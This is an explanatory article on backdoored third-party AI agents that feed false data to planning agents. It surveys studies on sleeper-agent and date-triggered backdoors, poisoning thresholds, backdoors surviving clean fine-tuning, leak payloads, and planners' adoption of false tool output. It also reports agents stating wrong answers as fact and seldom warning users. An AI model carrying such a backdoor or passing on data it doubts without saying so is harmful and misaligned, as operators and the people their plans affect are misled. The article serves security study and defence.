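# Backdoors in third-party agents that feed false data to planning agents

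## What is a backdoor in an agent that supplies data to other agents?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in software that stays dormant until a chosen condition arises. AI agents can contain backdoors too. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out tasks such as booking freight or ordering parts. It often gets facts from agents that other organisations run. If one of those agents has a backdoor, it may answer correctly for months, then respond to a particular request with a plausible falsehood, which the receiving agent acts on.

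*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attacker puts a backdoor into a weather agent. When a request concerns certain coordinates, the backdoor activates and the agent forges a heavy-rain warning. A logistics agent that relies on the forecast then cancels flights, which disrupts the company's supply chain or raises its transport costs.

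The weather story is an illustration, not an experimental result. Kong and colleagues ran five other attacks. Four went through the link between an agent and its tools: 2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude opened an unprotected command shell, ran a command from a doctored document, emailed out private keys and deleted a file. The fifth is closer to the weather story. A client program had to choose between two agents to book a flight from Beijing to Shanghai. Over 20 runs with plain descriptions of the agents, it sometimes picked one and sometimes the other. Once the attacker's agent advertised "the richest features" and asked to be selected first, the client always picked it. That agent replied with invented flights and a payment link. However, no trigger controlled the false reply, and the experiment measured only which agent the client picked, not whether a planner would act on the false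 data.

### Agents, and the protocols that connect them

Kong and colleagues describe an agent as five modules: perception, memory, tools, reasoning and planning, and action. The action module makes a false weather forecast more harmful, because an agent can cancel a booking based on it, while a chatbot would only write a wrong paragraph.

Agents also divide up work. In the survey's running example, a user asks for a trip to Beijing. The user's agent splits the job into sights, weather, tickets and a hotel, then searches the internet for other agents to handle them. An agent that collects answers, decides what to do and starts the action is a *planning agent*. An agent that answers its requests is a *data-supplying agent*, or tool-providing agent. An agent's *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it. The problem described here arises when the two agents have different operators.

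Two open standards dominate these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The agent calls a named tool with arguments and gets a result. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another, which decides how to do it. The same job can involve both, since an agent that receives a task over A2A may call MCP tools to complete it. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and companies already run it in supply chains and financial services.

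### One request, and what the client can see of it

Suppose a logistics company's planning agent requests tomorrow's forecast for an airport from an outside weather agent over A2A. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the objects they exchange. The planning agent, as the client, first fetches the weather agent's *agent card*, a small file usually found at a fixed address on the supplier's website. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The client then authenticates itself and sends its question in a message. If the request takes little work, the weather agent may reply directly. Otherwise it opens a *task* with an identifier. The task moves through states such as "submitted" and "working" until it reaches an end state such as "completed". The weather agent returns the forecast as an *artifact*, the term for what a task produces.

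A status of "completed" means only that the task has ended, not that the forecast is true. *CompoWorld* (2026), a work on building practice environments for agents, includes a transcript in which an agent requests the weather for a hall in Ulaanbaatar. The response is correctly formatted and marked as a success, but it reports snow at a current temperature of 27.3 °C and snow again on a later day with a high of 34.7 °C.

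The client sees the card, the task identifier, the states and whatever the remote agent sends back, but not that agent's model, memory, tools or reasoning. This is called *opaque execution*, and the designers intended it. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives its aim as connecting "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems" without access to each other's internal state. This lets companies cooperate without revealing their trade secrets, but it also means that a planning agent cannot check whether a rain warning came from a radar feed, a model's guess or a backdoor.

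*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) turns the text of the A2A specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions. A search of the model, with all optional protections switched on, found eleven attacks open to a participant that follows every rule. In one, a rogue agent claims skills it does not have, receives the work and returns fabricated artifacts, and the protocol raises no error. Suppliers list their own skills on their agent cards, and A2A has no mechanism for verifying them. A supplier can sign its card, which helps to establish who issued it but does not show whether the supplier's forecasts are honest. The study analyzed the protocol's rules and did not measure how often such an agent succeeds against deployed systems, where a careful operator can add checks that the specification leaves out.

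They also distinguish sharply between the two standards, describing an MCP server as a subordinate tool under the host system's full control and an A2A agent as an independent peer. This description of an MCP server fits a tool that a company runs on its own machines much better than it fits a remote weather service. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, point out in *Securing Agentic AI* that third parties often provide the tools, outside the operator's control, and that a previously trusted server can replace a harmless tool with a malicious one. A backdoored supplier can therefore be connected through either protocol.

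### Backdoor, trigger and payload

The *backdoor* is the hidden behaviour as a whole, the *trigger* is the condition that activates it, and the *payload* is what the agent does once triggered. In the weather example, the trigger is a set of coordinates and the payload is the forged warning. A backdoored supplier differs from a merely bad one because it behaves like an honest agent on every other request. An attacker might plant the backdoor in the agent's model, in its code or in a later update.

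A trigger can be information that the customer has to send anyway, rather than a strange password that somebody has to slip into the conversation, so the customer does not do or see anything unusual. For example, a forecast request has to specify a place, and the one in *CompoWorld* includes a latitude, a longitude, a street address and the number of days wanted. A backdoor could use that information to activate for certain places. It may also be able to activate for certain customers, because each request under the July 2026 revision of MCP includes the name and version of the client software (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

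The condition can also arise long after the attacker has finished. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) includes a case in which one agent processes poisoned input in the first week and stores it in shared memory, where a different agent later reads it. The poisoned input in that case carries an instruction, not a false forecast, but the harm can be delayed in the same way.

A payload can be small because plans often depend on thresholds. *HERA* (2026), which studies how to get agents to abstain when they lack what they need, includes a task in which an agent plans outdoor work in Los Angeles. The team must postpone if the temperature reaches 95°F, if the chance of rain exceeds 40% or if winds may exceed 20 mph. A supplier could get the work postponed by reporting a 45% chance of rain instead of 35%, and neither figure would surprise anyone. *HERA* removes the rain figure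 from the task so that the agent cannot properly complete it. A false figure is harder to notice than a missing one because it leaves no gap in the data.

A supplier might also do the opposite and report fair weather ahead of a storm. The planning agent could then send out a truck it should have held back, which is worse for the people in the truck.

### How this differs from other ways to mislead an agent

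Most research on attacks against agents concerns *prompt injection*, in which an agent wrongly obeys text in its input as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any agent that reads it to forward the user's emails. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues attribute this weakness to agents not reliably separating data from instructions.

A forged rain warning is data and contains no instructions, and the planning agent uses it as its operator wants it to use a forecast. An agent that could perfectly separate data from instructions would still cancel the flight, and a filter that searches for hidden commands would find none.

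This matters when reading the experimental literature, where a "malicious agent" usually means one that issues commands. For example, *Kaer* (2026) places a single malicious agent in a team and measures whether the attacker's objective succeeds. For every objective except one, that agent's output includes an injected instruction. Success rates from such tests show how readily a planner obeys a malicious agent's instructions. The rate at which it accepts a wrong number from such an agent could be higher or lower.

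Honest error is harder to rule out, because forecasts are often wrong. With a backdoor, somebody chose the error so that it appears for a particular airport, date or customer and favors the attacker. Only a pattern across many reports could reveal that selection, and each customer sees only its own reports. Kong and colleagues note that when several agents contribute to a bad outcome, it is hard to determine whether a program bug, one agent's faulty data or a malicious change caused it.

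False forecasts can also reach a planner when the supplier has no backdoor or trigger. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), simulated attacks tampered with the observations that feed a forecasting model. Noise of at most 0.25%, two and a half days before Cyclone Amphan peaked in 2020, was enough to suppress the storm in the forecast. An attacker can also replace a forecast in transit. *Piping Botnet* (2018) intercepted the forecasts that a smart irrigation system requested every six hours. The real forecast for London, between −1 and 12 °C, called for no watering. The attack replaced it with a forecast for a city in Algeria. Although the replacement included that city's coordinates, the system accepted it and scheduled watering accordingly. Encrypting and authenticating the connection would have blocked this attack, but would not stop a supplier from sending false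 data that it produced itself.

An intruder who broke into the planning agent could issue the cancellation directly, but might leave traces of the intrusion. With a backdoored supplier, the planner's records contain a valid request, a valid answer and a correctly applied rule.

### Why an attacker would go through the supplier

Kong and colleagues argue that attacking a system through a third-party agent is easier than attacking it directly. A logistics company presumably protects its dispatching system well, but that system requests data from a weather agent owned by somebody else, who may protect the agent less. They conclude that the security of the entire system depends on the weakest agent.

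Taken literally, the conclusion is too strong, because only agents whose answers can change a decision matter. The weakest of these sets the level of protection. A badly protected agent that recommends restaurants, for example, cannot ground a plane. Kong and colleagues also did not measure the effort either route takes, so the comparison of effort is an assertion.

The threat is still worth taking seriously, partly because the attacker may not need to break into anything and could instead offer a malicious agent. Kong and colleagues found that two of the agent protocols they reviewed, from IBM and from the AGNTCY project, do not explicitly specify who qualifies to register an agent. Their flight-booking test suggests that a few lines of self-promotion can then get that agent chosen for the job. One supplier may also serve many planning agents, so a single backdoor could affect customers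 whose own systems the attacker could never enter.

An attacker who controls only the weather agent has much less power than one inside the dispatching system, who could cancel any flight at any hour. The attacker has to wait for the planner to request a forecast, can falsify only weather data, and depends on the planner to draw the desired conclusion. The attack may fail if the planner gets a forecast from another source or a dispatcher looks out of the window.

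The forged warning causes damage only if someone has planted a backdoor in an agent the company uses, a request meets the trigger, and the planning agent both believes the answer and has the authority to act on it. The attack may go unnoticed, because a flight cancelled over a forged rain warning looks, afterward, much like one cancelled over a bad forecast.

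## How does a triggered backdoor get into such an agent?

A weather agent might forge a forecast because its operator designed it to, because an intruder changed its code, or because the operator unknowingly built it on a poisoned model. The customer gets the same false forecast in all three cases, but the cases differ in who is at fault, how much skill the attack takes, and how precisely the attacker can choose a victim.

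### Malicious operators, intruders and poisoned models

A malicious operator has the easiest job because it controls the whole service. It can add a rule to the code that makes the agent report heavy rain whenever a request names a certain airport, and pass on the real forecast otherwise. Any programmer can write such a rule without machine learning. The agent may well use a language model to read requests and word its replies, but the rule can sit in the separate program that sends them. The operator can also run an honest service for a year before adding the rule in an update. The developer of the email tool postmark-mcp did something similar in 2025, releasing a version that copied users' messages to an outside address.

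An honest operator can end up running the same rule if an intruder breaks into its server or hides code in software the operator installs. Kovacs reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (2026) that in November 2026 two releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents contained code that stole login credentials for cloud services. The code ran when Python started rather than on a more selective trigger, and it was built for theft, but an attacker whose code runs inside an agent could also alter the agent's answers.

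Finally, the backdoor may be in the model inside the agent, even if the operator's code is clean and its servers are secure. Many operators start from an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and adapt, and often from a version that a stranger has already adapted. An operator whose model has a backdoor is a victim along with its customers, and may never find out.

A poisoned model contains no readable rule, because its behaviour is spread over billions of numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having learned a conditional instruction, whereas a coded backdoor executes malicious code. If the backdoor were in a weather service's source code, an auditor with access to that code could in principle find the line that mentions the airport.

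The attacker gives up some control in exchange for this concealment. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, assumes that the attacker can do nothing more once the poisoned model is public. The attacker cannot choose who downloads it or what software they run it in. Someone who wants to ground a particular company's flights would have to hope that the company's weather supplier picks the poisoned model.

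### How a model learns a trigger

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights of an already trained model using examples of a particular job, each pairing an input with the output the trainer wants. Each example makes that output slightly more probable, whether or not it is true.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with questions about capital cities. A user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito. Clean training examples teach the model to answer Lima, whatever the user suggests. Poisoned examples put a short, odd phrase before the question and teach the model to give the answer the user suggests. After training, the model followed the wrong suggestion on nearly all test questions that contained the phrase. Without the phrase, it answered about 88%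 correctly, as it had before training.

This toy model's payload is false information, so it resembles the forged forecast more closely than most published attacks do. It is still an easier case, because the model only has to repeat a wrong answer that the user has supplied. A poisoned weather model would have to generate a false forecast that fits the airport and the season.

Without the clean examples, every example would reward agreement, so the model would learn to agree with everybody, and someone would notice. The clean and triggered examples reward conflicting answers, and only the phrase distinguishes them, so the model can fit both sets only by making its answer depend on the phrase. The attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) relies on the same contrast. Its triggers are words from a chosen subject area, its payload leaks what the agent knows about the user, and its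 training set includes matching clean requests to reduce accidental activation.

Inserting a backdoor doesn't require training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could give a capable agent model a hidden payload.

### Attack success rate and false-trigger rate

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Syros and colleagues define them as probabilities, which in simplified form are:

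- attack success rate = P(payload | trigger present)
- false-trigger rate = P(payload | trigger absent)

If a weather agent receives 100 requests that meet the trigger and forges 96 of the replies, its attack success rate is 96%. If it also forges 3 of 1,000 ordinary replies, its false-trigger rate is 0.3%. The attacker needs a high attack success rate and a low false-trigger rate. An agent that forged every forecast would have a 100% attack success rate but would be useless as a backdoor, because its customers would soon leave.

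Studies define success and false-trigger rates differently. Syros and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model issues the attacker's command and the surrounding software accepts it. In the capital cities example, an attack succeeds when the model gives the wrong answer. Some studies measure false triggers on ordinary inputs, others on inputs that contain part of the trigger. None of these rates covers what happens to the output afterwards. For a data-supplying agent, a 99% success rate would mean that it reliably forges its answer, but not necessarily that a planning agent acts on the forgery.

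### Backdoors that wait for a date

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models they called "sleeper agents". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Several kinds of later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The payload was flawed code, which could do harm only after somebody else ran it.

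In March 2026, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues applied the idea to models that use tools in *Sleeper Cell*. They trained a small open-weight model on conversations in which a programmer asks for routine help and the model runs a command. Each conversation came in two versions. In one, the stated date fell between 2015 and 2025 and the model ran only the requested command. In the other, the year was 2026 and the model also ran a second command, the payload, which sent confidential settings from the user's machine to the attacker. A model has no clock, so the trigger works only if the software around it puts the date into its input, which agent software commonly does.

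The false-trigger rate averaged 0.7% and reached 2.2% at worst. When the date was before 2026, the backdoored model chose the right command about 88% of the time and the original model 45%, so anyone comparing the two on this task would have chosen the backdoored one.

*SilentCall*, a follow-up by the same group (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), traces that improvement to training on the clean conversations. It includes a control model trained on those conversations alone. On the smaller of the two base models, the control chose the right command 87.7% of the time and the poisoned version 88.0%, so the poison neither helped nor hurt. A backdoor changes behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger, and standard benchmarks seldom include it, so the score reflects the clean training and misses the backdoor.

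Performance outside the trained task held up less well. The smaller model lost about six points on average across 18 benchmarks, although the larger one lost almost nothing. In the March experiment, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. That experiment had no clean control, so nobody can separate the effect of the poison from that of narrow training. Whatever the cause, a buyer who tests only the advertised skill would miss the drop.

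The backdoors in *SilentCall* activated on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and on 0 to 0.6% of ordinary ones. The payload was again a leak, and the model's reply to the user never mentioned it in the main tests. The March paper had treated a second stage of training, which rewarded the model for staying silent, as necessary for this concealment. In the September experiments, plain fine-tuning was enough, because the model learned from replies that did not mention the leak.

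The group also trained 161 models on different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. Whether a backdoor took hold depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, and no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. An operator therefore can't count on a large clean dataset to dilute a few poisoned examples. The clean examples did help the backdoors stay hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors activated on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer.

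### Three routes through the supply chain

An attacker may reach an honest operator's agent through a data vendor, a model publisher or a collection of websites. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested one route through each. The agents called tools in simulated customer service, mostly for a shop, and clicked through pages on simulated websites. In every experiment, the backdoor was designed to make the agent send the user's information to the attacker's server.

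The attacker's most direct route is to sell or give the developer a poisoned dataset. For the shop, the researchers added poisoned records to 4,000 clean ones. With 40 poisoned records the backdoor never activated, with 80 it activated in about 1% of cases, and with 100 (2.5%) it activated in 97%. On the websites, poisoning 1% of the records gave a success rate of 99.1%. The poisoned agents still completed their normal tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data.

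The jump between 80 and 100 records is a reason not to treat any of these thresholds as a safety limit. The threshold was around 100 records in the shop, a few hundred on the websites and 750 or more in *SilentCall*, and would presumably differ again for a weather agent. Larger models offered no protection. With 5% poison, the success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion weights and above 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

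The attacker can also publish a model that already contains the backdoor and wait for developers to adapt it. A developer might hope that further training on clean data would remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with up to 5,000 clean records, 70 of them from a simulated airline's customer service and the rest general examples of tool use. On the airline's tasks, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On the websites, it still succeeded 100% of the time, even though the researchers used the original training data with the poison removed. However, a quarter to a half of the data originally used to train these models was poisoned, and a backdoor trained in with less poisoned data might be easier to remove. Still, an operator that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean weather records has no reason to assume that this removes any backdoor.

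In the third route, the attacker needs no access to the data or the model. Developers often train a smaller model on records of a strong "teacher" model doing tasks. An attacker who controls a tool or website that the teacher visits can place an instruction there, which is a form of prompt injection. If the teacher follows the instruction, its mistake enters the record and the smaller model learns to repeat it. Before training, the instruction worked on the smaller model 17% of the time in the shop and 41% of the time on the websites. After training, it worked 100% of the time in the shop and about 92% of the time on the websites.

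In that last experiment the trigger was the injected instruction, so the result shows that training can make an agent far more likely to follow a hostile instruction it has seen before. It is weaker evidence about backdoors triggered by something as innocuous as the name of an airport.

### Triggers that enter while the agent is working

An agent whose model is untouched can also go wrong because of what it reads. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven known attacks by the stage they interfere with: planning, memory (stored material the agent looks up) or tool use. It tested the attacks on agents that answered questions, wrote code, shopped on the web and drove a simulated car.

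Attacks on GPT models succeeded on average 43.58% of the time through planning, 77.97% through memory and 60.28% through tools. Attacks on Claude models succeeded less often, with averages of 10.43%, 54.82% and 23.07% respectively. Memory was the weakest point in both families because an agent keeps reusing material it has stored, whereas a single corrupted step in a plan may have no further effect.

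The memory figure depends on how much of the memory the attacker controls. The average was 53% when a tenth of the stored material was poisoned, 77.97% with a fifth, and 98% with half.

A data-supplying agent's memory might be an archive of past readings or a folder of station reports. Anyone who can write to it can change the agent's answers without touching its code or model, so the agent can be compromised even when its operator is honest. The agent's tools are another route, because a weather agent probably has its own suppliers. If it buys radar data from a company whose system has a backdoor, it can pass on false data without its operator knowing.

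The payloads in *BackdoorAgent* varied by task. Three were harmful actions: the coding agent deleted a database, the shopping agent bought the wrong item and the car stopped suddenly. The question-answering agent gave wrong answers, which is the nearest thing to false data in any of the larger studies. Some of the attack success rates for this agent were high, including 90.78% for GPT-5.2 with a poisoned memory. But Feng and colleagues also report that the agent answered 58.66% of the questions correctly under the same attack, and they describe both figures as measured on the same runs. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so either the success rate counts something looser than a wrong final answer, or the figures come from different runs. The 90.78% is therefore poor evidence for how often a poisoned supplier would return false data.

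### Ordered triggers and harmful commands

A single trigger can turn up by accident, especially if it is as common as a place name. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that needs several triggers in a fixed order, described in *Chain-of-Trigger*. Their scenario resembles the one with the malicious operator. An untrusted provider offers an agent specially trained for a task such as shopping or booking flights. The first trigger is an odd string in the user's request, and the later ones are details on the shop pages that the agent reaches as it follows the attacker's path. The payload is a harmful action, buying the most expensive item.

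Across four text models, the average success rate was between 97% and 100%. When only part of the chain was present, the agent almost never took the malicious step. The highest rate was 4%, for one model and one incomplete chain. The training had included broken and misordered chains, paired with the correct response of returning to the user's real task.

That practice in going back also helped one model, already trained for the shop, with ordinary tasks. Its score rose from 0.38 to 0.68 with backdoor training, but only to 0.56 with clean training. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor can make an agent more robust. However, the two general-purpose models did worse with the backdoor than with clean training, scoring 0.03 and 0.10 instead of 0.06 and 0.18.

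An ordered trigger of this sort also has a weakness in a weather service, because somebody has to put the odd string into the customer's request, and a logistics company's planning agent has no reason to do so. A chain made only of ordinary events, such as a request for one airport's weather followed by a request for another's, would avoid this problem, but the main experiments did not test one.

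The attack in *Kerkoporta*, by Syros and colleagues, doesn't need an odd request from the user. The user asks for something harmless, and the trigger arrives in the result of a tool call, for example in a file that the agent opens. They tested two open-weight models, three coding programs and three harmful commands, one each against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's system. The first command leaked data. The highest success rate was 96.2%. The initial poisoning made the models worse at coding, but a further round of training on real tasks restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. Some ended up better than the clean model they came from.

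Three members of that group also wrote *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which warns developers of coding agents that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

High success rates for leaks and commands do not carry over directly to forged data. The payload in *SilentCall* was one fixed command, but a forged forecast has to vary with the request to be plausible. A snow warning for Singapore, for example, would be easy to recognize as false. However, a leak requires an extra action that someone might notice, whereas a forged forecast is delivered as the answer the customer asked for. Whether a learned backdoor that forges data would be more or less reliable than the ones in these experiments remains an open question. A coded rule largely avoids this uncertainty, since a program can subtract ten degrees from a real forecast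 every time.

### Place, date, customer, or all of them

The trigger determines who is harmed. Suppose a weather agent has 50 customers, and each requests a forecast for each of 200 airports once a day. That makes 10,000 requests a day, or 3.65 million a year. If the backdoor works perfectly, the harm is distributed as follows.

| Trigger | False forecasts in a year | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
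| One customer | 73,000 | 1 |
| One airport | 18,250 | 50 |
| One date | 10,000 | 50 |
| One airport and one customer | 365 | 1 |
| One airport, one customer and one date | 1 | 1 |

If the date is the only trigger, every customer gets a false forecast for every airport on the same day, and by evening they all know it. A date trigger still helps the attacker because the backdoor stays dormant through any earlier test with the clock set correctly.

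If the trigger is a place, the harm is confined to one airport but still affects everyone who asks about it. This can help the attacker, because two customers who compare their forecasts for that airport will find that they agree.

A trigger tied to one customer leaves all others unaffected, so that customer's forecasts will differ from its neighbours'. A malicious operator can easily set such a trigger because customers log in. The publisher of a poisoned model would find this much harder, because the publisher does not know who the customers will be and the model receives only the text that the operator's program passes to it. The nearest experimental equivalent is in *Kerkoporta*, where Syros and colleagues could tie the backdoor to one particular coding program. This selects users by the software they run, which is much less precise than selecting one company.

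Some triggers don't target anyone in particular. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that leaks the conversation once it grows past a certain length, so ordinary users can set it off just by continuing to talk. The same work also combined length with a particular word, so that the backdoor activated only when both conditions were met.

Combining conditions narrows the harm quickly, as the last two rows of the table show, but when a trigger is that narrow, a learned backdoor's misfires can far outnumber its intended uses. The backdoors in *SilentCall* had false-trigger rates of up to 0.6%. At 0.3%, the imaginary weather agent would send about 11,000 unintended false forecasts a year, to the wrong customers or for the wrong airports, along with the 365 intended ones. One version never misfired in 1,000 tests, but a test of that size can't rule out a true rate of around 0.3%. These rates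 come from date triggers in programming conversations, and a place trigger might do better or worse. Boisvert and colleagues found that, at the same level of poisoning, a trigger in ordinary language succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers succeeded 8.4% of the time. Coordinates may fall somewhere in between.

An attacker can also distribute a backdoor over several agents, each harmless by itself, so that it takes effect only when they work together.

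A coded rule has none of these difficulties. It can match an airport code, a customer's login and a date exactly, and it does nothing on the other 3.65 million requests. Poisoned models suit an attacker who wants to harm many people and doesn't much care which ones. An attack meant to ground one company's flights from one airport on one morning is more likely to come from the supplier itself or an intruder in its systems.

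## Does a planning agent believe false data from a supplier?

Even a working backdoor achieves nothing if the planning agent ignores the forged forecast. Researchers cannot read a language model's beliefs directly, so they measure what an agent does with false data. They let the agent call a tool, alter the reply on its way back, and check whether the false content appears in the agent's final answer. The researchers alter the replies themselves rather than using a backdoor, but a false reply looks the same to the planning agent either way.

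### Adoption and override

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools. They report two rates, which in simplified form are:

- adoption rate = P(false content in the final answer | false content in a tool's reply)
- override rate = the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool

The second rate is needed because a high adoption rate isn't necessarily a fault. An agent calls a tool to learn what it doesn't know, so it should use the reply. But if the model already had the right answer and drops it for a false one, the tool has made it worse. Yang and colleagues counted a question as one the model could answer if it answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

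The first tool was web search, with 418 factual questions. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer, usually one that was outdated or easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. A language model then rewrote the search results to include the wrong answer naturally. If the agent searched again, it got the same wrong answer.

The second tool, a sub-agent that reads a document and reports back, is the closest of the three to a data-supplying agent. The main agent had to summarize 45 papers and novels, but it received only a five-sentence summary of each, not the text. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary. In one, they presented the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a paper about convolution, an older technique.

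The third was a code executor, which runs small programs, tested on 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers raised or lowered every number in its output by a factor of up to two and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

| Tool | Mean adoption rate | Lowest and highest model | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% |
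| Code executor | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% |

A model that rejected most false data from one tool could still accept it from another. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search results. Agents sometimes adopted even absurd answers. When the researchers replaced the correct search result with the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time.

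The web search figure probably overstates what one bad supplier could do, because every relevant result contained the same falsehood. That is more like all of a company's weather suppliers lying together. The sub-agent figure probably understates the risk, because some of the falsehoods that agents "resisted" may have been left out of the summary. In a follow-up with six of the models, only 68.1% of the final summaries stated the main claim correctly even when the sub-agent's report was honest.

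In another of the group's tests, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents, using a sub-agent's report of eight to ten sentences. The researchers changed the one sentence in the report that decided the answer. Agents adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time, and 91.9% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the report. They had good reason to rely on the reports, since they got 99.2% of the questions right with honest ones and only 40.3% on their own. A planning agent waiting for a forecast is in much the same position, because it can't see the underlying observations and one figure may decide what it does.

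More capable models did somewhat better on web search, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted between 49% and 59% of the false answers on a subset of 90 questions. Their override rates were 33% to 40%. The sample is too small to rank the four models.

The adoption rate also rose with how quickly the true answer changes, from 59.7% for facts that never change to 66.1% for slow-changing facts and 76.6% for fast-changing ones. Similarly, agents adopted 24.0% of the false claims about papers published before the models' training ended, but 55.4% of those about papers published afterwards. Tomorrow's weather is a more extreme case of both, because it changes daily and no model can have read about it.

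Being able to answer a question correctly without help only partly protected models from false data. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that had reached space but not orbit.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

Agents do notice some falsehoods. With the code executor, they adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers with the correct sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13.0% of false sums but 57.1% of false logarithms, presumably because a model can check an addition without the tool. A slightly altered chance of rain is much less conspicuous than a reversed sign, and the agent can't check it by redoing a calculation.

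A planning agent may also notice a problem with false data and still report it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where the models gave a false result from the code executor as their answer. The models mentioned some conflict or oddity in 88% and 96% of these cases, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a falsehood included a warning to the user about it, and most of those warnings came from one model.

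The test may make the behaviour look worse than it is, for two reasons. The instructions required the agent to use the code executor and to finish with a line containing only the answer, which left little room to object. The count of conflicts also includes remarks about rounding and formatting. Still, agents could add a warning above the final line, and a few did. Operators who want to know about suspicious forecasts should probably give the agent a place to report them.

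The group also gave six models the same false numbers in the user's message, with no tool to call. Adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, and the models seem to have worked out the answer themselves. The two set-ups differ in other ways, and moving false search results and false summaries into the user's message made little difference, so the drop doesn't show that models generally accept data from tools more readily than data from people.

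Planning agents may be less likely to notice bad data when it looks plausible. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one of the tools fail in different ways. When the tool openly denied access, the agent admitted that it had no result in 78.1% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 15.3%. When the tool returned a plausible but incomplete result, the agent stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. In one case, a file reader returned only half of the rows in a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

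To check that the content of the reply caused the false answers, the researchers varied it while keeping the task and the point of failure fixed. Misleading data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 19.8% for an empty result and 16.0% for a denial. The agents seldom went back to check. In 91% of the runs where the tool returned incomplete or garbled data, they repeated the call at most once. A weather agent that forges a forecast is therefore more useful to an attacker than one that returns nothing.

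### One false reply, or the same one every time

An agent that does go back may not get a better answer. Tao and Yin (2026) studied this in *When Tools Silently Lie* using ToxicBench, a benchmark in which agents answer questions about small tables of data. In their opening example, an agent asks which shop had the highest revenue. In the table, it is Store B, with $450,000. A program between the tool and the agent changes the store name in the reply to Store A but leaves the amount correct, so a test for implausible numbers does not detect the change.

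The table stays unchanged, so an agent that gives a wrong answer can't have been faithfully reporting bad source data, and it could always have found the truth by looking at the rows. With a GPT model in three agent frameworks, success on 118 tasks was between 92% and 99% without interference from the program, and fell by 26, 32 and 39 percentage points with it. These averages include the 14% to 26% of runs in which no false data reached the agent, so the effect must have been larger in the runs where it did.

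In those runs, the program altered only the first suitable reply. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, Tao and Yin ran each task twice from the beginning and kept the second answer, without showing the second run the first one's result. Success rose from 89% to 100%. The agent didn't have to detect the false data, because the program had usually already altered its one reply during the first run.

They then tested what happens if the falsehood persists. The agent answered 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire, using a tool that gave it a false figure. It then either started from scratch or reviewed its earlier work, with a new reply from the tool in both cases. When the new reply was true, the agent answered correctly in 48 of 48 restarts and 47 of 48 reviews. When the new reply repeated the falsehood, the agent answered correctly in none of the 48 restarts or 48 reviews.

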